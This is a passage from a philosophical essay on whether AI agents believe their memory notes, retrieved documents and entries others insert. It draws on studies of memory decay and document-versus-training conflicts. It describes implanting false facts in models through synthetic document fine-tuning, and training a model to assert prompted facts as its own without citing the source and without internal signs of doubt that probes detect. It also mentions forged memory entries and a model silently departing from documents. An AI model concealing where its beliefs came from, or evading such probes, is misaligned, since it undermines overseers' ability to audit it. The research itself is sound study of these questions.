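The method relies on correct answers tending to recur when a model answers the same question repeatedly, while invented ones vary. A model with a firm misconception could still support it every time. This makes the method a weaker test of whether a claim is true, but not of whether the model accepts it, because people accept falsehoods too.

### How mistakes spread through an agent's own records

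An agent that approves its own notes can still harm its later work. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that stored past tasks with their outputs. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one predicted a car's path, and one identified types of network attack. For each new task, the agent received one to four similar past tasks as examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

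The researchers compared four rules for adding results to the store. The strict rule represented careful human review, which they simulated by comparing each result with the correct answer. The figures show the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| What the agent added | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every result | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
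| Results a language model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Results that passed the strict check | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Saving every result without approval made two of the agents clearly worse. Requiring a language model's approval nearly doubled accuracy on health records, but the driving agent still did worse than it had with its original store. If this approval counts as endorsement, an agent can endorse its records and do worse because of them.

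Xiong and colleagues also found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, which they call experience-following. Some resemblance is expected, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. A second version of the driving experiment gives stronger evidence that agents copy mistakes. In it, the agent retrieved the same examples but with correct paths in place of its own. The two versions performed differently from the start, and the gap grew when the agent saved everything or relied on a language model's approval. With the strict check, the agent gradually caught up with the error-free version and overtook it after roughly 2,000 tasks.

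A predicted path is not a sentence that an agent can accept as true. The rules and strategies tested by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, are closer to ordinary notes. They describe how an error could survive the deletion of the rule that contained it. An agent reads a faulty rule, $s_{\text{parent}}$, and acts on it, producing a record $e_j$. A model later infers a new rule, $s_{\text{candidate}}$, from a set of records $H$ that includes $e_j$:

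$$s_{\text{parent}} \longrightarrow e_j \longrightarrow H \longrightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$$

Suppose an agent wrongly notes that the tests need Redis and afterwards starts Redis before every test run. Redis will be running in all its successful runs, so a later session may conclude from them that the tests need it. Even if someone has deleted the note, the agent can accept the same mistake again, this time with apparent evidence.

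Wang and colleagues call this process error reproduction. Their evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which is consistent with the process but does not prove that it occurs. They also found that, in all four settings, agents did better when they used the guidance they had inferred for the current task and then discarded it than when they stored it. In a text-based game of household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7 per cent when it stored it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0 and 92.7 per cent. An agent may therefore do better to work out its conclusions again from its records than to rely on conclusions it accepted earlier.

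### Merged notes

According to Anthropic, Claude Code reminds Claude to shorten MEMORY.md and to merge or drop stale entries when the file approaches its size limit. Suppose Claude has learned by testing that the API tests need Redis, and a user has told it that the payment tests need a database. If Claude merges the two notes into "the tests need Redis and a database", the new note implies that every test needs both. Claude may have accepted both original notes without accepting this broader claim. Merging could be a new endorsement if Claude compared the new note with the originals and kept it because it fitted them. If Claude was only trying to save space, the note may contain a claim that nobody accepted.

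Repeated rewriting can ruin notes that began with good information. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without memory. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100 per cent to 52.6 per cent by the tenth round. When it wrote lessons from the whole set at once, its accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The solutions were correct in both cases, so the incremental rewriting caused the loss.

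Zhang and colleagues found that, when rewriting, the models grouped puzzles that had little in common, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted lessons too closely to the examples they had seen. The merged Redis note has the second of these faults, because it no longer lists which tests need which program.

Giving agents more control over their notes didn't prevent the decline. In another experiment, four agents could inspect, revise and delete their own memory. All four improved at first and then got worse. The agent using GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without memory, reached 80 per cent with it, and fell to 68 per cent by step 400. The agent using Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58 per cent to 48 per cent, still above the 40 per cent it scored without memory.

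*Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models rarely invent memories in normal use but do so more often when they make hundreds of updates in a row. Accounting tasks were especially vulnerable because one missing or invented transaction usually makes the final settlement wrong.

### New models and changes of mind

When a user switches Claude Code to a newer model, that model reads notes its predecessor wrote. Whether the notes still meet the past-endorsement condition depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the whole system of model, tools and memory store, its earlier acceptance may carry over when one part changes. If the agent is only the model, the successor has inherited another agent's notes and has to accept them for itself. The first view fits how people use these systems, since they expect a project's memory to survive an upgrade. But it implies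 that an agent can have endorsed something its current model has never considered.

Zhang and colleagues tested a handover in which GPT-5.4 built a store of lessons for household tasks and the smaller GPT-5-nano then kept updating it. After the handover, the store became less useful to all three Qwen models that used it, none of which had written any of the lessons. The reported results don't separate the effect of changing models from that of continued rewriting, but they show that a store can deteriorate after a handover even if a strong model accepted its original contents.

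A model may also reject a correct note. *TASK Memory* (2026) examines notes that update a fact the model learned in training, such as where someone works. In five of ten combinations of model and dataset, models used the note 14.8 to 28.6 percentage points less often when they would have given the old fact without it. Such a note can fail the condition of automatic endorsement even if its history is ideal.

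In other cases the agent is right to reject a note, for example when it discovers that the project no longer uses Redis. Until then, the outdated note can be an ordinary false belief. Afterwards, the note may stay in the file, but the agent would no longer act on it. The note is there because the agent once endorsed it, but it would be odd to say that the agent still believes it. The time stamp on a Claude Code note helps a later session judge how current it is.

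An agent can also be wrong to reject an entry. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had repeatedly led to poor results. With the strict check, this raised accuracy on health records from 38.89 to 42.65 per cent, but when a language model judged the results, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.67 to 53.08 per cent.

### Is a note a memory or a message from an earlier session?

In these cases, should a new session treat a note as something it remembers or as something another agent has told it? Philosophers have a similar dispute about human memory. In *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, Barnett describes a detective who works out from clues who committed a murder and later tells the chief of police. Even if the detective doesn't recall the clues as he speaks, they are still his reasons for believing the conclusion, while the chief's only reason is that the detective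 says so. Years later, the detective has forgotten the whole case and finds his conclusion in a lost diary. Barnett argues that the detective is now in the same position as the chief, because he needs a reason to trust the diary.

Barnett opposes the "diary model" of memory. On that model, whenever someone remembers a fact, they are first aware that they seem to remember it, and whether they should believe it depends on how much reason they have to trust their memory.

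Barnett's objection rests on two cases. In the first, a person formed one belief for good reasons on Monday and another for bad reasons on Tuesday. By Wednesday, they have forgotten neither set of reasons, so they can reasonably give up the second belief and keep the first. In the second case, someone finds two conclusions in an old diary, one originally based on good reasons and the other on bad ones. They read only the conclusions, so it would be irrational to accept one and not the other. Barnett concludes that memory usually preserves a belief along with its reasons, whereas reading a forgotten diary creates a new belief for a new reason.

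An agent can easily be in the same position as the diary's reader. Suppose one session found by testing that Redis was necessary, guessed from a filename that the tests also needed a message queue, and saved both as plain statements. A new session that sees only these sentences has no reason to trust one more than the other. The notes exist because the earlier session accepted both claims, but the later session still has to decide whether to accept them.

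Barnett allows that someone like Otto may be different. If Otto's diary is part of his mind, it can preserve his reasons as well as his beliefs. In Barnett's version, Otto has recorded that he learned the museum's address from a trusted source. That source's word can be his reason for believing the address even when he doesn't look up who told him. A Redis note could preserve the agent's reasons in the same way, but only if the test results are saved with it. Barnett leaves cases of forgotten evidence open, so even if a bare note, saved without its evidence, is a belief, he doesn't explain what justifies it.

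By contrast, Longworth (2021) argues in *Preserving Reasons* that testimony can preserve reasons too. When a speaker with good reasons tells someone something, the listener may come to believe it for the same reasons. If so, a later session that treats the note as testimony could still base its belief on the original test. Barnett objects that a listener may be unable to tell a well-informed speaker from a careless one. It would then be irrational to believe only the well-informed one, even if that speaker has better reasons. The agent has the same difficulty with its two notes.

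The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a time-slice view of rationality, on which what a person should believe now depends only on their present mental states. Their past beliefs have no more authority than other people's beliefs. Hedden can agree with Barnett about reasons a person still remembers, because these are part of their present state. But on Hedden's view, a test whose results are lost can't directly support what an agent believes now. A later session would need a present reason to think its notes are usually accurate, just as it would for a developer's document. The time-slice view fits AI agents better than people, since little besides the store connects one session to the next. But it only covers what an agent should believe, and a later session may still believe a note without good reason.

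### Agents that check their notes

If a note is like testimony, it may be sensible to tell an agent to check its notes before using them. But an agent that follows this instruction doesn't automatically endorse its notes. It resembles Dotto, who remembers names correctly but doesn't trust his memory.

Aizawa develops the objection with the example of a man who trusts his memory for faces until a science article wrongly convinces him it is unreliable. The man seems to have the same memories as before. Aizawa also compares Dan with Doubting Dan, who gives the same answers as Dan in a memory test but thinks he is getting everything wrong. Aizawa concludes that trust has nothing to do with whether someone has a memory. Weiskopf replies that Dotto remembers the names but doesn't believe what he remembers, because belief requires endorsement and memory doesn't.

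Weiskopf's distinction works well for agents. Suppose a developer adds an instruction to verify every note. The stored notes don't change, so the agent loses no information. Whether it still believes them depends on what it does next. If it treats the Redis note as a hypothesis and runs the tests without Redis, it doesn't yet believe the note. If it says the note may be wrong but always starts Redis anyway, its actions suggest that it believes the note. An agent that checks only before a risky step may still believe its notes, like someone who knows a friend's address but looks it up before sending a valuable parcel.

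The instruction to check notes affects both the agent's own notes and inserted entries, unless the agent can tell them apart. It helps only if the check doesn't depend on the note. If the agent searches its past sessions, it may find only successful runs in which it started Redis because of the note, so it needs to run the tests without Redis to see whether they require it.

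## Does an agent believe the documents its developer supplied?

An agent has processed any note it saves at least once, but it may never have seen most of the documents its developer supplied. A company might give its programming agent an engineering handbook, several years of incident reports and the manuals for all its tools. If the fact that the API tests need Redis appears on one page of the handbook, the agent could work for months before that page enters its context window.

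### How a page reaches the model

Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md file in full, but thousands of pages would usually take up too much of the context window. Developers often use retrieval-augmented generation instead. Software searches the collection for a few relevant passages, and the model answers with those passages in view. The process usually has four steps:

1. Software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long.
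2. An encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the software saves these lists in an index. Passages about similar things get similar lists.
3. When a request arrives, the encoder turns it into numbers in the same way, and a search program looks for the passages with the most similar lists.
4. Software copies the best few passages into the context window, and the model reads them together with the request.

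If $q$ is the list for the request and $v_i$ the list for passage $i$, a common measure of similarity is

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot v_i}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, pictured as arrows. It is highest when the arrows point the same way.

If the company's documents are split into 20,000 passages and each search loads five, the model has read only a quarter of them after 1,000 searches, even if no passage repeats. It doesn't retain that quarter either, because the context window empties at the end of each session. The encoder has processed every passage, but it is designed to place texts on the same subject near one another, so a false sentence about Redis may be right beside a true one.

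Splitting can also change what a passage appears to claim. For example, the handbook's sentence about Redis might come several paragraphs into a section headed "Versions before 3.0". If the software splits the section between the heading and that sentence, the model gets the sentence without the restriction. The passage then appears to apply to all versions, a claim the developer never accepted despite writing every word of the passage.

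### Lotte's history and Sabinus's slaves

An agent whose developer supplied its documents is in much the same position as Lotte, who completely trusts the 37 volumes of history she has downloaded, and the person whose phone holds all the facts about Icelandic fishing. Wikforss adds an ignorant student who downloads a textbook on ancient philosophy. Farkas contrasts Lotte with a scholar who knows the same history well.

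Wikforss sees a problem with saying that Lotte even believes what is in the volumes, let alone knows it, and the comparison with the scholar supports this view. The scholar needn't have better evidence for each fact, since Lotte's source may be excellent. But the scholar can notice that a famine in one volume helps explain a revolt in another without being asked to look up either, while Lotte has to think of the right search first.

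Wheeler's *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* retells a much older case from a letter by the Roman philosopher Seneca. Calvisius Sabinus was a rich man with such a bad memory that he sometimes forgot the names of Ulysses, Achilles and Priam. He bought several expensive slaves, had each of them memorise poetry, and stationed them at the end of his couch during dinner parties so that he could ask them for verses to repeat, though he often failed even to repeat them. Sabinus thinks he knows whatever anyone in his household knows, and one of his hangers-on suggests that he take up wrestling, since he owns so many healthy slaves.

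It is not obvious whether owning a stored memory counts as remembering it. Wheeler approaches this question through experiments that Betsy Sparrow and colleagues published in 2011. Participants typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Those who thought the computer would delete the statements later recalled more of them than those who thought it would save them. Explicitly asking participants to remember the statements made no significant difference. In a further study, when people did not remember a statement, they tended to remember which folder held it.

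Wheeler says that whether someone who remembers only the folder knows the fact depends on whether the computer is part of her mind or a tool that her mind uses. In the first case she knows the fact before she looks, and in the second she knows only how to find it. So we can't discover whether the handbook holds the agent's beliefs by first asking what the agent knows, because we would have to assume a view about the handbook to answer.

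The participants in the experiments knew where to look, but an agent may not know what its corpus covers. In some systems, the search runs before the model sees the request, so the agent finds passages in its context window without having decided to look anything up.

Developers also often give the same corpus to many agents. Gertler imagines that Otto shares his notebook with a twin brother, Ingo, who has the same illness. Each trusts the other's entries as much as his own, and neither can tell who wrote what. If the notebook holds both men's beliefs, they share a single belief state about the museum's address rather than merely agreeing about it, so their minds overlap. Gertler finds this troubling because each of us seems to have a kind of access to our own mind that nobody else has.

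By the same reasoning, one page of a handbook could hold a belief for a thousand agents, and a developer who edited the page would change what they all believe. This objection is weaker for AI agents than for people, because copies of a model can already share one file of weights. If that file can hold general knowledge for many agents, the fact that they share a page doesn't prevent it from holding their beliefs.

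### Trusting a whole corpus in advance

The agent has not accepted the page about Redis, but it may have accepted the handbook as a whole, perhaps because its instructions describe the handbook as reliable or because it has found good answers there before. As with the fishing facts, this satisfies the past-endorsement condition only if accepting the whole counts as accepting each part.

Probability gives one way to say what wholesale trust amounts to. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, treat trust in a set of documents as a prior, an estimate of how often the documents are right that the system holds before it examines a particular passage. Suppose a passage contradicts the model's own answer, so that at most one of them is right. Let $D$ mean that the document is right, $W$ that the model's own answer is right, and $E$ the evidence about this particular conflict. Then

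$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(W \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid W)}$$

If the handbook is right in eight out of ten such conflicts and the model is right in one, the odds start at eight to one for the handbook. But the passage might mention a version of the software that the project has since dropped. If such a mention is 16 times as likely when the model is right as when the handbook is right, finding one changes the odds to two to one for the model. An agent can therefore trust the handbook highly and still reject a passage in it on first reading.

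An agent that trusts the documents as a whole can still expect errors in them. If it expects 90 per cent of its 20,000 passages to be right, it expects 2,000 to be wrong, and it doesn't know which. An author may likewise believe every claim in her book while admitting that the book probably contains mistakes, but she has considered each claim, whereas the agent has only a general estimate of how many passages are right.

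Before the agent reads a passage, it seems to have only a disposition to believe it. The philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes this from a dispositional belief, which a person already holds even when she isn't thinking about it. Someone about to open a trusted encyclopedia at the entry on Bolivia is ready to believe what it says about the country's rivers, but she doesn't believe it yet. Clark and Chalmers can reply that Otto, too, has to open his notebook. But Otto has already accepted the address written there and consults the notebook all the time, while the agent has neither accepted nor consulted a page that no search has returned.

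Believing every document is also awkward when the documents contradict each other, as several years of company documents probably will, because it would commit the agent to both the old instructions and the new ones. If both are in the context window, the model will usually notice the conflict. The models in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) detected conflicts between documents over 89.8 per cent of the time, but they were less likely to change their answer when the document confirming it came first. Search ranking could therefore affect which page an agent accepts, even though a high rank is not evidence of truth. If the pages never appear together, the agent might follow one on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

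Accepting something on another's behalf can commit them to it but can't make them believe it, so a developer can't give an agent beliefs by endorsing the handbook for it. The developer accepted the page about Redis and put it in the corpus for that reason, so the developer, not the agent, meets both parts of the past-endorsement condition. Similarly, a lawyer who accepts a contract for a client can bind her to terms she has never read, but he can't make her believe that the terms are fair. The developer's acceptance may still be a good reason to hold a company responsible for what its agent tells customers.

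The developer may not have read the page either. Engineers can index a company's entire shared drive, and the only person who ever accepted the sentence may be an employee who left years ago. Counting the developer as part of the agent wouldn't avoid the problem. The larger system would include someone who had accepted the handbook, but Sabinus didn't know the poems even though his household included people who did.

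Gertler's Elsa let a demon choose her beliefs because she wanted to be rid of some unpleasant ones. She never endorsed the particular beliefs it chose, but Gertler counts her blanket consent as past endorsement. Gertler compares this with Clark and Chalmers's suggestion that an unusually trusting computer user's mind might extend as far as the Internet. The demon's dishonesty makes no difference, because Clark and Chalmers's conditions for belief don't require a reliable source.

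Clark and Chalmers require that the person has endorsed the information, but Elsa accepted only its source. When she consented, the demon hadn't yet decided what to make her believe. Lotte's 37 volumes already had fixed contents when she chose to trust them. A developer's handbook may be more like the demon, because the developer can rewrite it after the agent has agreed to trust it. If consenting to a source doesn't count as endorsing its contents, Elsa's case doesn't meet the condition after all, and neither does an unread page of the handbook.

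The model may also disagree with a retrieved passage, which is only text in its context window, whereas Elsa can't refuse what the demon gives her.

### When a document contradicts the model's training

Early experiments with documents that contradicted a model's training seemed to conflict. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept the answer they had learned in training about 47 per cent of the time, but Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models switched to the document's answer about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to how the documents were made. Longpre's team had replaced a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage no longer fitted, while Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

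Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. Each model saw one sentence stating a wrong answer. In one condition, the sentence came before the question. In another, the model had already given its own answer in an earlier turn. For 100 of the questions, the model received an instruction to use its own knowledge and not the document. The table gives the percentage of answers that adopted the false statement.

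| Model | Statement alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

Without any document, the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so they did not always have a correct belief to give up. But even on the third of the questions that covered the most widely read topics, Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted the false statement 98.7 per cent of the time when it appeared alone.

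The last column suggests that these figures do not show automatic endorsement. Someone who had come to believe that a different person directed the film would keep saying so when asked to answer from her own knowledge, but Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly went back to their old answers. They may have taken the original question to be about the document, as a student does when answering "according to the textbook". However, the instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so some of the change could be a sensible loss of trust.

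Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, first checked what each model believed. They counted an answer as a belief only if the model gave it under several wordings of the question and rejected the alternative. They then showed the model a passage that agreed with the belief, plausibly contradicted it or implausibly contradicted it. For example, a model might believe that boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction would attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

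When GPT-5.2 was told to rely only on its own knowledge, it gave its original answer 89.2 per cent of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8 per cent with an implausible contradiction and 33.7 per cent with a plausible one. A plausible document can therefore influence a model told to ignore it, which is closer to persuading the model than to being quoted by it. The plausible answers came from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so changing its answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. What GPT-5.2 had learned in training also interfered when it had to answer from the passage alone. It did about 31 percentage points worse with implausible contradictions than with agreeing passages.

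Pham Van and Tran kept each question the same and changed only the facts supplied with it. In one comparison, they gave models a wrong context for questions the models had answered correctly without help. Although the models were free to use their own knowledge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave the right answer only 8.2 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 12.0 per cent. However, Llama seldom adopted the false answer. It gave a wrong answer in about a fifth of these cases and mostly gave no answer.

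Pham Van and Tran also built a system that has the model write out its knowledge, with a confidence level for each statement, before it answers. With it, the share of correct answers to the same questions rose to 67.0 per cent for Qwen and 32.2 per cent for Llama. The documents had not erased what the models learned in training. Each model could produce either of two incompatible answers, and the answering procedure helped determine which one it gave.

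Models sometimes override a document they should follow. According to *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude often argued in its written reasoning that a source was misinformation before departing from it, while GPT-4o tended to discuss the document without mentioning the departure. An agent may therefore follow most of its developer's handbook and still refuse to follow a page that conflicts with its training on a sensitive subject.

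Jeripity Venkata, Sun and colleagues, and Pham Van and Tran all found that models give considerable weight to whatever is in the context window. None of them compared documents from different suppliers, so their results don't show that a model trusts its developer more than anyone else.

### The argument from training

Someone might still deny that the handbook holds the agent's beliefs on the grounds that a developer chose its contents and the agent never endorsed them. But developers also chose the text on which the model trained. Suppose the model knows from training that Redis keeps its data mainly in memory. It had no opportunity to accept or refuse that fact. This suggests an argument:

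1. Developers chose the text that taught the model this fact about Redis, and the model never endorsed the fact.
2. If a developer's choice without the agent's endorsement prevents something from being the agent's belief, the agent doesn't believe this fact.
3. If the agent believes anything, it believes facts like this one.
4. So if the agent believes anything, a developer's choice without the agent's endorsement doesn't prevent something from being its belief.

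Anyone who thinks that some of the agent's notes are beliefs therefore needs a different reason to exclude the handbook's contents from its beliefs. The argument doesn't show that the agent believes the handbook, because a file in an index may differ from the weights in other ways. Researchers can find out which differences matter by giving a model the same claim once in an indexed file and once through training.

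### Facts that researchers trained into a model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested 24 false facts this way, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. They used a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then wrote 40,000 varied documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the most effective one. They also tried a technique that edits the weights directly, which did poorly throughout.

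Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth: whether the model used a false fact in tasks that didn't mention it, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether this affected related tasks, they had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget.

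The trained models usually passed these indirect tests, and so did the models that had the fact in their prompt. The researchers also told each model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, and they had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Under this pressure, the trained models mostly stood by the fact, and some tried to persuade the other model of it, but the prompted models often gave it up.

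Success also depended on the kind of fact:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held up, and the strictest internal test missed it |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up, and the strictest test missed three out of five |
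| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up, but the strictest test detected it |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny, and the strictest test detected it |

The internal tests used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activity and predict whether it treats a statement as true. A standard probe classified most of the falsehoods as true, whether the model had been trained on them or given them in a prompt. For the stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and looked for any single pattern that separated the false facts from true statements. Such a pattern doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the false facts, because it may come from the style of the synthetic documents.

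The model that had learned the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model resembles a person who has inconsistent beliefs, or who has learned a formula without connecting it to much else.

Resistance to pressure is an imperfect sign of belief, since an agent that reasons well gives up a false belief when shown strong evidence against it. But resistance does help to distinguish belief from pretence. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false fact was true, it answered direct questions accordingly but dropped the fact once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning.

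Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to remove the difference between the routes in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about false facts, always placing the relevant fact in a marked field of the prompt. They then tested the model with new facts in that field. A response counted towards the "belief rate" only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

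The original model often went along with a false fact too, but it nearly always cited the prompt. The trained model asserted the fact as its own knowledge and invented supporting details. It also stopped showing internal signs of doubt. When Sutradhar and Roger used a decoder to read the model's middle layers, words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared no more often than they did for true facts. Under repeated push-back, though, the false facts held up less well than facts that researchers had trained in individually.

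The scoring rule matters to the question of origin because it counts an answer that names its source as a failure of belief. That suits researchers who want a model to treat the fact like something it learned in training, but it would be a poor rule for people. Otto may cite his notebook when he says the museum is on 53rd Street, and an engineer may cite the handbook, though both believe what they say. A model may therefore score low because it is honest about where it got a fact, or high because it has stopped naming the source. Sutradhar and Roger warn of the latter in the version of their model that they also rewarded for not mentioning the prompt.

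Slocum and colleagues supplied the facts by both routes, so who supplied them can't explain why the trained ones lasted longer. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the training documents seemed made no strong difference, and the plausibility of the fact mattered much more. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly suggests that whether an implanted belief holds across contexts probably depends mostly on its content "rather than its provenance".

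### Does training form the believer?

The best reply to the argument from training is that training creates the agent, while a handbook gives information to an agent that already exists. Training could not bypass the agent's judgement because the agent had none yet, just as a child has none when it forms its first beliefs. The agent can assess its handbook, so it may be reasonable to require that it does.

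This distinguishes a model's original training from its handbook, but it misclassifies the implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues began with a finished assistant that could already answer questions about baking and criticise false claims. They changed its weights without giving it a chance to object, much as the dean's brainwashers changed Beth. The model then used 450°F in recipes and defended that temperature in debate. We may doubt that the belief is the model's own, but its behaviour gives us as much reason to say it holds this belief as to say it believes most of what it learned earlier.

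A defender could answer that every change to the weights forms a slightly different believer, whenever it happens. The distinction then depends on whether something is located in the weights or in a file. Someone who accepts the extended mind thesis can't treat location as decisive, and so needs to explain what the weights do that a file doesn't.

Training on varied documents helps a model connect facts to one another. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Using more prompts made little difference when they asked about a fact directly, but much more when they tested its indirect consequences. After varied training, a false baking temperature can affect an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. If the temperature is only on an indexed page about cakes, it can affect the estimate only if a search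 about maintenance happens to return that page.

The page about Redis also has a narrower role than a belief usually has, because it guides the agent only when a request resembles the page's wording. Suppose a user asks how much memory a new test machine needs. An agent that believed the tests needed Redis would include the memory Redis uses. But a search for memory requirements may not return the page, and the agent would then leave Redis out.

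A developer can widen that role without changing the weights by loading the page at the start of every session. The model then has the sentence in its context window when it plans the new machine, and the prompted facts in the baking experiments show that text there can influence quite indirect conclusions. If the agent also relies on the sentence and doesn't treat it merely as what the handbook says, the case for calling it a belief is about as good as Otto's on every condition except past endorsement. Most of the handbook is never loaded and relied on in this way, and the same would be true if the agent had written all 20,000 passages itself and left them in the same index.

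## Does an agent believe an entry that someone else inserted?

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe the new information if someone tampered with his notebook. They leave this and several other puzzle cases open because they doubt that all of them have definite answers. When only some of the conditions drawn from Otto's case hold, the answer may be indeterminate or depend on the context in which someone asks.

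Suppose a forger changes "53rd" to "51st" overnight, in Otto's handwriting. In the morning Otto still carries the notebook everywhere, can open it easily and accepts what he reads there. The only condition he fails is past endorsement, because he never accepted that the museum was on 51st Street. Clark and Chalmers doubt that belief requires past endorsement, so their approach suggests that he believes the forged address, though less clearly than he believed the real one.

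The disagreement is about the time before he reads the entry. Once he has read it, he consciously believes that the museum is on 51st Street. Even Gertler, who doesn't count standing beliefs as mental in the full sense, accepts this.

### A notebook swapped for an hour

In Gertler's version, someone secretly swaps Otto's notebook for a copy that differs only in giving the museum's address as 51st Street. The original is back about an hour later, and Otto notices neither switch. Gertler says the copy is there too briefly for its contents to be his beliefs, so it fails the constancy condition as well as past endorsement.

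She uses the case to argue that Otto has, in principle, no better access to his own standing beliefs than other people do. If he consults the substitute notebook to find out what he believes about the museum, he gets the wrong answer. He has assumed that the notebook in his hand plays the right role in his life, and anyone else who used it to learn his beliefs would have to assume the same.

Otto may have the substitute notebook only briefly, but that is a weak reason to deny that he believes the new address. Inga can believe a false rumour for an hour before someone corrects her. And if nobody returned the original notebook, the substitute would eventually become as constant in Otto's life as the original was, even though the false address would still have the same origin. Clark and Chalmers suggest that constancy might be a disposition. If it is, the substitute meets the condition immediately,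 because Otto would consult whatever notebook he found in his pocket.

The substitute also contains all of Otto's other entries. If none of its contents are his beliefs, then for an hour he loses nearly everything he believes, and he gets it back without noticing. Judging each entry separately is more plausible. The correct entries are there because Otto once accepted them and someone copied them, and only the false address lacks this history. The swapped notebook therefore raises the same problem as the forged entry.

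If the false address counts as Otto's belief for that hour, he makes no mistake when he uses the substitute to find out what he believes. But then anyone could change his beliefs while he slept by writing in his notebook.

The effect of an inserted entry depends more on how many sessions it is present for than on how many hours it stays in the memory file. If someone adds a line and removes it between two sessions, the model never sees it, but a line present for even one session may guide everything the agent does in that session.

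### Entries from a twin, a user or another agent

Most people who add to an agent's memory mean no harm. Their entries resemble Ingo's in the notebook he shares with his brother Otto, where neither can tell who wrote what. Gertler's objection that the brothers' minds would overlap applies only if Ingo's entries can be Otto's beliefs. A strict past-endorsement condition would count them as Otto's beliefs only if he had also accepted them. The notebook would then hold two sets of beliefs, one for each brother, and neither could tell which set was his. Since both brothers consult all the entries in the same way, this division would not help explain what either of them does.

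Clark and Chalmers don't seem to require past endorsement in their examples of shared memory. They think one partner in an unusually interdependent couple could play the role of Otto's notebook for the other, and that this mainly requires a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name, and his wife Nell, who rarely forgot one and recognised people for him in crowded hotel lobbies. Nothing in the example suggests that he had accepted each name beforehand.

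One could keep a version of the condition by requiring that someone Otto trusts accepted the entry. This would include Ingo's sincere entries and exclude the forger's, because the forger doesn't think the museum is on 51st Street. But it would also exclude an entry that Ingo wrote as a joke, even though Otto relies on it exactly as he relies on the rest.

Agents can share a store in much the same way. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a research group's agent that learns one member's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and records them in a shared "playbook". It may later draw on them to answer another member. The paper warns that this could leak unpublished work. The session with the second member would also rely on entries from the session with the first, as Otto relies on Ingo's. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of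 agents with persistent memory, warns that errors can spread through a shared store faster than checks on individual agents can contain them, "because each agent trusts the substrate".

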